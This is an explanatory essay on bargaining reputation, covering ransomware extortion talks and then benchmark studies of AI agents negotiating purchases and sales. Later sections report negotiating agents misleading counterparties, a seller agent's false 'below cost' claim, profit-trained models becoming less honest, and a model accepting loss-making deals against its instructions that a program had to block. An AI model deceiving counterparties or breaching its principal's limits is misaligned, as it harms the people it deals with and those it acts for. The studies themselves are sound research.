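The analysis also covers opponents who learn that the other dispute has ended but not who gave in. A settlement then makes the central player look more flexible even if it won. If each side was equally likely to have given in, the remaining opponent halves its estimate of the central player's reputation. When all three players start with a reputation of 0.2, there is an equilibrium where the central player gives in to both opponents at the start about 35% of the time. Each opponent then expects about $438,000 instead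 of $300,000. Hiding who conceded does not protect the central player, because a commitment type would be less likely to settle at all.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser give only a numerical example for three opponents. The central player has a reputation of 0.23 and its opponents 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The opponent with 0.2 gains 0.13 of the value of one dispute, while the central player and the other two opponents lose.

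### Should victims publish a gang's concessions?

Some concessions by ransomware gangs are public. For example, Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Chats* lists three negotiations with a group called Mallox. In one, the demand fell from $37,500 to $30,000. In another, it fell from $20,000 to $19,987 over 62 messages. A hacker also published LockBit's database, including its chats, in May 2025, according to *Inside LockBit*.

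Seeing what others paid can help a buyer. In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, Grennan and Swanson (2016) studied hospitals that gained access, at different times, to information on the prices other hospitals paid, and found that they then negotiated lower prices. Where a hospital had been paying a high price for a large quantity, savings averaged 3.9% on items that doctors choose themselves, such as coronary stents, and 1.6% on ordinary commodities.

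A seller who knows that other buyers will see a discount has a reason to refuse it. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad‐Hurson, 2023) found a similar effect in wages. When colleagues can see each other's pay, a raise for one worker leads others to renegotiate, so an employer can credibly refuse to pay anyone a high wage, and average wages fall. The effect is small where workers have little individual bargaining power, presumably because few of them would have won a high wage anyway. A summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights suggests that publishing salaries across firms may avoid the problem, because a raise at one firm does not oblige another to match it.

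A gang that bargains with many victims is more like the single employer. Suppose a victim asks a gang to cut its price from $600,000 to $400,000, and 40 later victims would each pay $6,000 less after reading about the discount. Agreeing would cost the gang $240,000 in later ransoms. If the victim would pay $600,000 after a refusal, the gang refuses. The victim then pays $200,000 more than it would have in a private chat, and later victims have no discount to read about. If the victim would otherwise walk away, the gang still gains $160,000 by agreeing, and later victims pay less.

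Publishing discounts therefore helps most when the victims who win them could really have left. Publishing them also gives all victims a reason to convince the crew that they would leave.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model with disputes in sequence predicts that the first opponent gains from the later dispute, while the reasoning about the crew's discount predicts that it loses. The predictions differ because, in the model, giving in to one opponent means giving in to all, and the first opponent becomes more credible by holding out. A crew can give one victim a modest discount without losing everything else, and a frightened first-time victim is unlikely to work out the equilibrium. The pay research is probably the better guide to individual discounts.

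Publishing evidence of empty threats seems more useful than publishing discounts. Ekmekci and Zhang's *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) adds a court to Abreu and Gul's model. A player with a sound claim goes to court as soon as it has its evidence, so each day without a case suggests that the player is bluffing. If chances to go to court come quickly enough, a bluffer has to settle immediately on the other side's terms. A ransomware crew has no court to go to, but if later victims could see that it keeps extending its deadlines, it would lose credibility for a similar reason.

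Publishing a negotiation chat can also hurt the victim involved. In October 2021, the Conti gang found that journalists had its chat with the Japanese electronics maker JVCKenwood. The Record's *Conti gang threatens to dump victim data if ransom negotiations leak* reports that Conti broke off the talks and said it would publish the company's data. It threatened to do the same to other victims whose chats leaked, and said that if a chat appeared after the victim had paid, it would publish another victim's files in retaliation. Conti wrote that it would sacrifice "another 10 mln" to protect its reputation. The article argues that gangs readily break such rules for a large payment, but a victim who is still negotiating can't count on that.

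Waiting to publish a chat until the talks are over avoids the first danger but not the second. A published chat also shows other gangs how the victim gave way, and *Haggling with hackers surprising lessons from 50 negotiations with ransomware gangs* (2023) warns that advice drawn from such chats may encourage victims to pay. A confidential record like the one kidnap insurers share at Lloyd's would avoid most of these problems, but the crew would still have a reason to refuse discounts because later victims would hear about them.

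### Where extortion departs from the model

A company facing its first ransom note has no record of refusing, so the ransomware crew can judge it only by similar firms. If the crew thinks hardly any of those firms would hold out forever, the crew has the better reputation, and in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model its visible concessions then do it no harm. Most victims in the police data refused to pay, but refusing does not make a firm a commitment type, meaning one that stays in the dispute and insists on its share. A firm with good backups stops negotiating instead. A payment ban or a strict insurer comes closer to giving a victim the kind of reputation the model requires.

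A gang's reputation is also less unified than the central player's. Forescout, a security company, examined how LockBit's affiliates negotiated in the leaked chats. One affiliate stayed cooperative with three Asian companies and reached deals with two of them. The third stopped replying, and its data never appeared. Another affiliate, BaleyBeach, made high demands of two American financial institutions and bombarded their staff with emails and calls. Neither case had ended when the chats leaked. A victim who read the first affiliate's chats would have learned little about how BaleyBeach negotiated.

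Gangs also change their names, which lets them leave behind a reputation for giving in, but they lose any reputation for handing over working decryption keys too. Published chats can sometimes reveal a name change. Marchive (2023), a journalist who has collected more than 150 negotiations, found one script in 17 of them and another in eight. He also found the same password on samples of stolen files in four REvil cases and four Conti cases, which may mean that some people worked for both gangs.

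Most victims of a ransomware gang never see its chats with other victims, so they judge it by what it chooses to show. Leak sites leave out the discounts that gangs have given. According to Sophos, some gangs display press coverage on their leak sites, which makes them look like a serious threat to new victims, and some seek out journalists.

But punishing a refusal can backfire. *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2013) studies a long-lived player that bargains with a series of short-lived opponents, where a failed deal reveals private information about that player. The long-lived player may let deals fail to build a reputation that makes later opponents yield, but it risks losing that reputation. A gang takes a similar risk when it publishes a victim's files. If the damage turns out to be small, later victims can see that the threat was weaker than it sounded.

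An insurer or response firm can also be the central player, bargaining with several gangs. If those gangs share information, it weakens its position with the others by conceding to one. It therefore has good reason to keep its own concessions private while it collects information about the gangs' concessions.

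## AI agents that buy from the same supplier all year

An insurer's private record of a gang's concessions helps only if its negotiator checks the record next time and refuses to pay more. AI agents that buy for companies likewise need to check what a supplier conceded before and refuse to pay more. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do this by having 18 language models each run an online retail business for a simulated year.

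### Suppliers that follow a formula

Each model starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four stores at once. It researches the market, haggles over stock in written messages, sets retail prices and ships orders. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year. Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, built the 6,886 products and 576 suppliers from data on the company's shopping sites. Every model played the year five times, for a total of 90 simulated years.

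A language model writes the suppliers' messages, but a formula decides every price, concession and refusal. If a language model made those decisions too, prices would vary by chance between runs, and a persuasive buyer could talk a supplier into selling below its reservation price. The formula comes from TERMS-Bench, a test of single negotiations introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The test was designed for a similar reason, since when two language models bargain with each other, a researcher can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model under test or from its opponent. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart's messages may sound friendly or threatening, but the tone never changes the price.

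One simulated supplier, Ridge Express, sells packets of herbal pills. It opens at about ¥150 a packet and will not go below ¥101.27, and a store can resell the packet for ¥199.75. The buyer sees the opening quote and the resale price but not the supplier's minimum. After each offer it turns down, the supplier lowers its price by part of the gap between its last quote and its minimum. For these pills, the toughest type of honest supplier lowers its price by about 16% of that gap if the buyer does not raise its offer. If the buyer has been raising its offers by ¥14 or more a round, this supplier does not lower its price at all.

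The agent has to keep its own price history, because no tool lists past deals and the program deletes the oldest messages without leaving a trace once the transcript reaches about 120,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent can save up to 20 notes that the program never deletes. These notes should be enough, because a model bought the same product from the same honest supplier more than once in only about 25 cases a year, and a list of 25 prices is short.

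### The best price so far

If Ridge Express has once sold the pills for ¥103.11, its reservation price must be ¥103.11 or less. Reservation prices in the simulation never change, so this upper limit stays valid, and each lower price the buyer gets brings the limit down. The buyer should therefore open each new negotiation at or below the lowest price it has paid.

The buyer risks little by opening low. A supplier can walk away only from an offer below its reservation price, and only from the fifth round onward, by which time most negotiations have ended. Repeating the old price usually works too. Under the published formula, the most common type of honest supplier accepts an offer of ¥103.11 between a third and a half of the time. If it refuses, the buyer can repeat the offer, and the supplier accepts one of three such offers about 80% of the time. The toughest honest type does so slightly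 more than half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave in sooner. On day 83 of one run, it offered Ridge Express ¥102, and the supplier asked for ¥131.44. The model wrote that its last lot had cost ¥103.11 and offered the same price again. The supplier came down to ¥118.92. The model made a "final" offer of ¥110, then accepted the supplier's counteroffer of ¥116.74, which was ¥13.63 more than it had paid for the last lot. It never got the price back to its old level in later orders that year.

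### How dishonest suppliers defeat the rule

Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds, and the buyer has no list of them. They open at the same prices as honest suppliers.

Ninety-two of the suppliers have an inflated reservation price, on average 22% above an honest supplier's. For the herbal pills, the inflated price would be ¥110.26. A buyer that bargained one of these suppliers down to ¥110.26 and held it there all year would follow the rule perfectly and still overpay by ¥9 a packet. The best past price shows how low this supplier will go, but not whether a competitor would charge less.

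A buyer can protect itself by asking several suppliers for quotes, since every product category has at least seven honest ones. The models searched little, and in a year the widest search by any model reached 14.3% of the honest suppliers and the narrowest 2.4%. Fraudulent suppliers also concede more slowly, lowering their price by 0.8% to 1.7% of the resale price at a time, compared with 3.9% to 9.9% for honest suppliers. A buyer could notice this, but only if it doesn't accept an early quote. A third of the fraudulent suppliers also promise a very large discount on the next order, then open the next negotiation at the usual price.

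The other 60 frauds bargain like honest suppliers but send defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the order, which makes the buyer's price record misleading. In one run, GPT-5.5 agreed to pay ¥112 each for 150 packets of ibuprofen, but only 103 arrived, so it paid ¥163 for each packet it received. A buyer that recorded the agreed price and later looked for its best past price would buy from that supplier again. Across all the runs, 943 of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers were for a product that the model bought from the same supplier at least twice.

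A buyer could avoid this by recording what it received as well as what it agreed to. For example, *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade talks between countries, gives each negotiating agent a memory that stores the partner, the terms, whether the partner signed and what happened after settlement. When the agent searches this memory, the deals that turned out best in practice appear first.

### Did the models pay less over the year?

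Fan and colleagues studied 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier. They calculated how much more the model paid each time than its own best earlier price, as a share of the bargaining range, and averaged the results. They then shuffled the order of the prices 400 times, recalculated the average, and divided the real average by the shuffled one. A ratio below 1 means that prices tended to fall over the year, and a ratio above 1 means that they tended to rise.

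Suppose a model buys the pills three times, for ¥110, ¥120 and ¥130 in some order. Averaged over all six possible orders, it overpays by ¥8.33 per repeat purchase, compared with the lowest price it had already paid.

| Prices in the order paid | Overpaid on second purchase | Overpaid on third purchase | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¥130, ¥120, ¥110 | ¥0 | ¥0 | ¥0 | 0 |
| ¥120, ¥110, ¥130 | ¥0 | ¥20 | ¥10 | 1.2 |
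| ¥110, ¥120, ¥130 | ¥10 | ¥20 | ¥15 | 1.8 |

Sixteen of the 18 models had ratios above 1, meaning that prices drifted up, and for 15 of them the rise was too large to put down to chance. The two exceptions were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.83, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.92. Only Qwen's drop was clearly too large to put down to chance. Alibaba also designed the test, although it has published the code for others to check.

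A model can have a high ratio and still lose little, because the ratio compares the model only with itself. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a ratio of 1.57, but its prices varied so little that it overpaid by only about 4% of the bargaining range, or roughly ¥4 on a packet of pills. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview overpaid by about 7%. Its prices started higher and varied more, so it had more room to improve, but it still bargained less well than Fable 5 over the whole year.

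Fan and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the upward drift but can't separate their effects. The program deletes the messages in which the model won its best prices. The models use their notes in only 2.1% of their actions. Nobody retrains the models during the year, so any improvement has to come from reasoning about their own records.

Taking more notes does not seem to be enough on its own. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview used its notes about 38 times a year and Fable 5 about 34 times, yet their prices moved in opposite directions. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of agents trading in changing markets, found that saving useful experience and applying it are separate skills. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but had saved only one entry, a general rule that it kept reusing. Google's Gemini saved 93 entries, which the graders rated highly, but made the worst use of them. In the Ridge Express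 negotiation, the model also had the right number but didn't stick to it.

### Good bargainers and rich ones

The models that bargained best did not make the most money. The table shows the share of the bargaining range that the buyer kept on deals with honest suppliers. A buyer that always accepted the opening quote would keep half.

| Model | Money at year end | Share of range kept | Deals in the year | Spending that went to frauds | Repeat-price ratio |
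|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 67% | 282 | 18.5% | 1.22 |
| Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 77% | 177 | 3.5% | 1.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 71% | 230 | 6.1% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 81% | 74 | 0.1% | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | ¥190,000 | 78% | 65 | 2.1% | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | 60% | 49 | 17.2% | 1.55 |

At these rates, Claude Opus 4.7 would pay about ¥120 for the pills and GPT-5.6 Sol about ¥134. Opus 4.7 would make about a fifth more on each packet before other costs, but GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly four times as many deals. GPT-5.6 Sol also paid fraudulent suppliers an average of ¥689,000 a year, well over twice what Opus 4.7 ended with. It could afford this because most frauds overcharge moderately or deliver most of the order.

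Fan and colleagues calculate that buying at the supplier's reservation price instead of the opening quote multiplies the profit on a typical fashion item by 2.4 and on a snack by 2.8, but the models spent only 6% of their actions talking to suppliers. The toughest honest suppliers made up 11.3% of all honest suppliers but received 4.8% of the money.

### Rehearsing against a model of the opponent

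A buyer can look up the lowest price in its history, and it can also use past negotiations to predict how its opponent will answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues have an agent make such predictions in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a Google Research paper published in February 2026.

The first experiment tested whether models improve without help. A seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a limit of 63 bargained over the same item 20 times and could see every earlier conversation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both sides, and each side followed one of seven instructions, such as to be cunning, act desperate or insist on fairness. In most of the 49 pairings, the last five negotiations had about the same results as the first five. No instruction was best against every opponent.

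Their method adds these steps before each message:

- A second language model reads all the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and then plays the opponent's part. When unsure, it assumes a reply that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try things.
- The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each.
- For each message, the two models play out the rest of the negotiation.
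- The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

The design adapts *fictitious play*, an old method in which a player assumes its opponent will behave as it has on average so far and chooses the best reply. With a little randomness added, fictitious play is a no-regret algorithm in simple games. Liu and colleagues also show that errors in the model of the opponent add up but don't compound. If the model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points at each of five remaining turns, the estimated value of a message is off by at most 15% of the largest possible gain.

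The method did better than the alternatives in 11 of 12 comparisons across three other language models and two games. In the price negotiation, agents using it gained between 2.8 (Claude Sonnet 4 as seller) and 18.5 (Qwen3 as seller) over agents without it. These figures appear to be percentages of the 20 points at stake, so the larger gain would be 3.7 points per negotiation. Asking a model to think for longer sometimes made its results worse.

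With four candidate messages, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens as without the method. Going from four to six candidates nearly doubled token use and added almost nothing to the gains. A company would pay for the extra tokens on a large contract, but probably not on an order of 50 packets of pills.

The agent still did well when Liu and colleagues changed the opponent's limit before every negotiation, so it was learning something about how the opponent bargains as well as how much the opponent could pay. However, it averages over the opponent's past behavior, so an optimizing opponent could mislead it by being generous first and tough later. The opponents in these experiments did adapt to the agent, and some had their own methods for learning from earlier rounds, but none had instructions to sacrifice early deals to mislead it.

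### When the supplier changes too

Suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* do not learn from earlier negotiations. The program that writes their messages receives a log of past deals, so a supplier may thank a customer for its loyalty, but the pricing formula restarts in each negotiation with the same reservation price. Paying ¥116.74 today does not raise the supplier's opening quote next month, so there is no ratchet effect.

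A supplier that learned from earlier negotiations could quickly tell the models apart. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5 never accepted an opening quote from an honest supplier, while Kimi K2.6 did so more often than any other model. A supplier that pooled its records across customers could raise its opening quote for just the buyers that behaved like Kimi K2.6.

The best-price rule also depends on the supplier's costs staying the same. If Ridge Express's reservation price rose to ¥120, a buyer that insisted on ¥103.11 would never buy the pills again. *Experience Rot* (2026) measured a similar problem in agents that use software tools. When the agents' experience was out of date, their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task of the same kind to 26% after ten, whereas with valid experience it stayed at 97% or more. A buying agent should record the date of each price and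 treat several refusals of an old price as a sign that the supplier's costs may have changed.

Some companies already use agents that learn from all their counterparties, which doesn't require retraining the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026), for instance, gives customer-service agents a shared memory where each can save lessons from one customer for use with the next.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, tested a selling agent of this kind on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site, with more than 200,000 merchants. The agent keeps notes on each merchant and also shares a playbook of up to 50 selling strategies across all of them. It rates a strategy by

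(1 + successes) / (2 + attempts)

so an untried strategy starts at 0.5, and one that has worked seven times out of ten stands at 0.67. A language model first judges whether each result was due to the strategy, and the formula ignores results that it blames on something else. The agent also favours strategies with few attempts, which means that some merchants receive an untested pitch so that the agent can learn how well it works.

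The experiment compared versions of the agent with a language model that had neither notes nor playbook.

| Version | Merchants who completed a deal | Merchants who reached the first sales milestone | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and shared playbook | +15.8% | +35.8% | −9.2% |
| Notes on each merchant only | +12.6% | +22.3% | −11.2% |
| Shared playbook only | +10.1% | +34.5% | −6.3% |

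The playbook helped mostly at the start, when the agent knew little about the merchant. Most of the gain in completed deals came without it, and adding it to the notes raised completed deals by only about 3 points, which may be chance. If 5% of merchants complete a deal, two identical versions with 30,000 merchants each would often differ by that much. The experiment measured sales, not prices, so it can't show whether merchants got worse terms from an agent that had learned from others.

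*STARK* (2026) comes closer to bargaining. Its assistant helps 40 account managers at one company negotiate terms with vendors, and keeps a shared memory of what worked. In an eight-week trial, 200 vendors each negotiated three similar deals, one with the assistant's full memory, one with memory that wasn't shared between managers, and one with no memory. The full memory cut negotiating rounds by 18%, compared with about 11% without sharing. New employees gained most from what their colleagues had learned. The share of deals that met or beat the company's target also rose by 9 percentage points.

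Vendors may like quicker deals, but the target was the company's, so some of those 9 points probably came from worse terms for the vendors. These vendors will negotiate with the company again, so they have a reason to start holding back once they realise that a concession to one manager will reach the other 39. Eight weeks was probably too short for that to happen.

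## AI agents that know more than the other side

The assistant in the vendor trial gave account managers knowledge that the vendors lacked, but people still did the bargaining. An AI agent that bargains alone must also use what it knows to get a better deal. In 2026, several research groups tested whether current models can do this within a single negotiation.

### Knowing what the other side wants

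In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for these terms, and the researchers drew new ones for every negotiation. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A buyer that learns the seller cares mainly about price could pay a little more for the warranty and colour it wants.

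In the table, 0 is the worst contract a party could accept and 1 is its ideal. Each row shows averages over the completed deals from 100 negotiations.

| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer's gain from having the list was small and could be due to chance. When only the seller had it, the buyer did clearly better and the seller, if anything, did worse. With failed talks counted as zero, the seller's average fell from 0.39 to 0.31.

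The agents understood the lists. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers wrote about the seller's priorities in their reasoning was correct, though informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. But sellers mostly used the information to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

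Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before every offer, to write down what it would give and what it would ask for in return. Among informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

In 123 sales of the same type of car, the final price followed the opening price closely and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Nobody assigned the opening prices at random, so this is only a correlation, but other experiments also suggest that the opening price matters. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close, which earned it the largest share of the gains and the most deals.

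### Knowing the other side's limit

A reservation price is easier to use than a list of preferences, because an agent that knows the buyer can pay $2.60 can ask for $2.50. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the bargaining range. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the opposite when each of five models bargained against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap.

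For a bag of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was a random amount between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was a random amount between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time and could add a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. An informed agent knew the other side's exact limit, and an uninformed one knew only the range.

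| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

Uninformed agents did well because they made demands that an informed agent would have thought hopeless. If the seller's limit is $1.90, a buyer who knows only the range of possible limits may open at $1.30. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides were informed. They later conceded a lot but still finished ahead. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. Not knowing the other side's limit worked like a commitment to a tough position, much as a flexible player can gain by appearing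 to be a commitment type.

The informed agents also misled their opponents without profiting from it. Another language model rated the agents' honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means helping the other side against their own interest. Their averages were between 1.0 and 1.3.

A false claim can even prevent a deal that would have benefited both sides. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller with a cost of $22.40 that told a buyer $25 was below its cost. The buyer, whose limit was $26.60, concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above $25 and offered no more than $26. The seller refused that too, and both got nothing.

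Erdogan and colleagues also found conditions in which knowing the other side's limit helps. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in negotiations of two, four or six messages. With two messages, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses. In all ten models, sellers who made that offer earned more when they knew the buyer's exact limit than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, knowing the limit didn't help sellers in nine of the ten models, since they could only accept or refuse.

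When both sides knew each other's limits and had six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of the bargaining range if they spoke first and 17.4% if they spoke second. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the range almost equally under the same conditions.

Most of these models could therefore use a known limit when a single calculation was enough, but many did badly when they had to hold out over several rounds. A victim of extortion shouldn't rely on this weakness, because a crew that has found the victim's limit in stolen files can make one final demand. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, allows for tougher opponents by measuring how much an agent loses by revealing its limit to an opponent that follows a fixed, rational formula.

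### Training on past results

Training can teach an agent to use its information advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for profit in simulated negotiations. It bargained 16 times in each situation against an untrained copy of itself that stayed the same.

When a buyer trained this way knew the seller's limit, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the bargaining range. Training an informed seller with one of two methods raised the price by 47% of the range. The average sale then closed just above the buyer's limit, and the buyer's share fell from 63% to −3%. The reward did not include honesty, and the trained seller's honesty score fell by 0.72 points and the trained buyer's by about 0.35.

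The seller's reward explains why it pushed past the buyer's limit:

reward = (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the seller's limit is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.60, the seller earns a reward of 1 for a sale at $2.60 and 1.025 for a sale at $2.62. The seller could gain from prices above the buyer's limit because the untrained buyer sometimes accepted a loss. After training, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points, but the seller earned more on average. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained seller lost so many sales that it earned less than before training.

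A company that retrains its agent on transcripts and final prices runs the same risk. These records usually don't show whether the statements in them were true or whether the customer regretted the deal. A one-time counterparty never returns to complain, so the data contain no penalty for misleading it. The company could subtract refunds, cancellations and disputes from the recorded profit to account for at least the deceptions that customers discover. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test whether returning customers would discourage deception, because their agents remembered nothing between negotiations.

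Training on results doesn't always make an agent tougher. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Training the models on their own results against a fixed opponent then brought back many of the lost deals but reduced their share. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a loss. They recommend an explicit penalty for accepting a deal beyond the agent's limit, but haven't yet tested one.

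### A check on every deal

Many agents need protection from their own mistakes as well as from their opponents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a shop and a supplier agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The shop knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the supplier knew only that both were equally likely. They used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

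Both sides had instructions not to accept a loss. In the 2,160 negotiations where each model faced a copy of itself, the weakest model from each company produced loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time. The middle models did so 0.6% of the time and the strongest never did. Most of these contracts came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%).

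In about four-fifths of the bad contracts, the shop had overestimated its revenue. Suppose it orders 40 units to sell at $60 each, and demand averages 40 but varies by about 10 units either way. Multiplying 40 by $60 gives $2,400, so paying $2,250 for the order seems to leave a profit of $150. But the shop sells fewer than 40 units on slow days and can't sell more than 40 on busy ones, so it sells only about 36 on average. That brings in $2,161, so the shop loses $89 on average.

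A *hard check* is a separate program that calculates the result of each deal and blocks any that breaks the limit, even if the model has agreed to it. Liang and Xu recommend one for weaker models, though they didn't test it, and think lighter monitoring is enough for stronger ones. Erdogan and colleagues' results are a reason to use one with every model. Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, tried to accept a loss in 13 of 270 negotiations. In one, it agreed to pay $55 for an item worth $41.40 to it, although it had calculated the loss in its private explanation and recommended refusing. The program running the experiment blocked all 13 deals.

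The check must use the right calculation, because a program that only multiplied 40 by $60 would have approved the shop's contract. The check also won't stop an agent from paying its full limit when it could have paid less. An agent that buys repeatedly from one supplier can add a lower ceiling based on the prices it paid before.

### Choosing the agent's patience

Liang and Xu also told each agent how patient both sides were, using discount factors like the advertisers' γ, where higher means more patient. When the shop's discount factor was 0.9 and the supplier's was 0.4, the shop got 71% of the joint profit. When the two were swapped, it got 40%. Theory predicts about 91% and 13%, so the shop's share moved in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split.

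Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on how the profit is divided. It accounts for 90% of the variation their analysis explains, but the analysis explains only about 15% of the total, so patience accounts for roughly 14% of the total. The division also differed greatly between models. When both sides used the same model, shops run by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 91% of the profit and those run by GPT-5.2 kept 38%.

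The patience written into a prompt need not match the owner's real patience. Agents exchange offers in seconds, while the owner's costs depend on how long approvals and deliveries take. Liang and Xu therefore compared settings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 against an opponent set to 0.9, and valued the results at the owner's true patience:

- If the owner's true number was 0.9, suppliers did best with the matching setting in all nine models. Shops did better with a less patient setting in five of the nine.
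- If the true number was 0.7, suppliers did best by exaggerating their patience to 0.9 in seven models. For shops, the best setting varied by model.

No single rule suits every agent, so a firm would need to try several settings in simulated negotiations with the model it plans to use. Liang and Xu tested patience only when both agents knew both numbers. A real opponent may not know or believe the agent's number, and the setting could then have less effect.

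### Keeping the limit secret

Telling an agent to hide its limit doesn't reliably work. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. As sellers, three of the models often revealed their minimum early, despite instructions not to. People given the same task settled at a median of $230,000, while GPT-4.1-mini settled at the seller's minimum. GPT-4o-mini also settled there, although it wasn't one of the three models that often revealed their minimum, so disclosure doesn't fully explain the low prices.

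Larger models leak private information too. *MAGPIE* (2025) compared agents told explicitly what to keep private with agents that had to work it out from context. With explicit instructions, the share of private facts that leaked fell by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A firm could instead leave the limit out of the prompt, treating the agent like a human negotiator it doesn't fully trust. The program that checks each deal would store the limit and give the agent one offer at a time. None of these experiments tested an agent that didn't know its own limit.

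An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if its messages don't. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of a customer with a secret $3,000 budget for health insurance, whose agent makes large concessions at first and smaller ones later. If the agent offers $2,000, $2,500, $2,750 and $2,875, each increase is half the one before, so the insurer can work out that the offers are approaching $3,000. The paper proposes adding randomness to the offers and proves a limit on how much they can then reveal.

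An insurer that had already met the same agent working for hundreds of other customers would need fewer offers to recognise the pattern.
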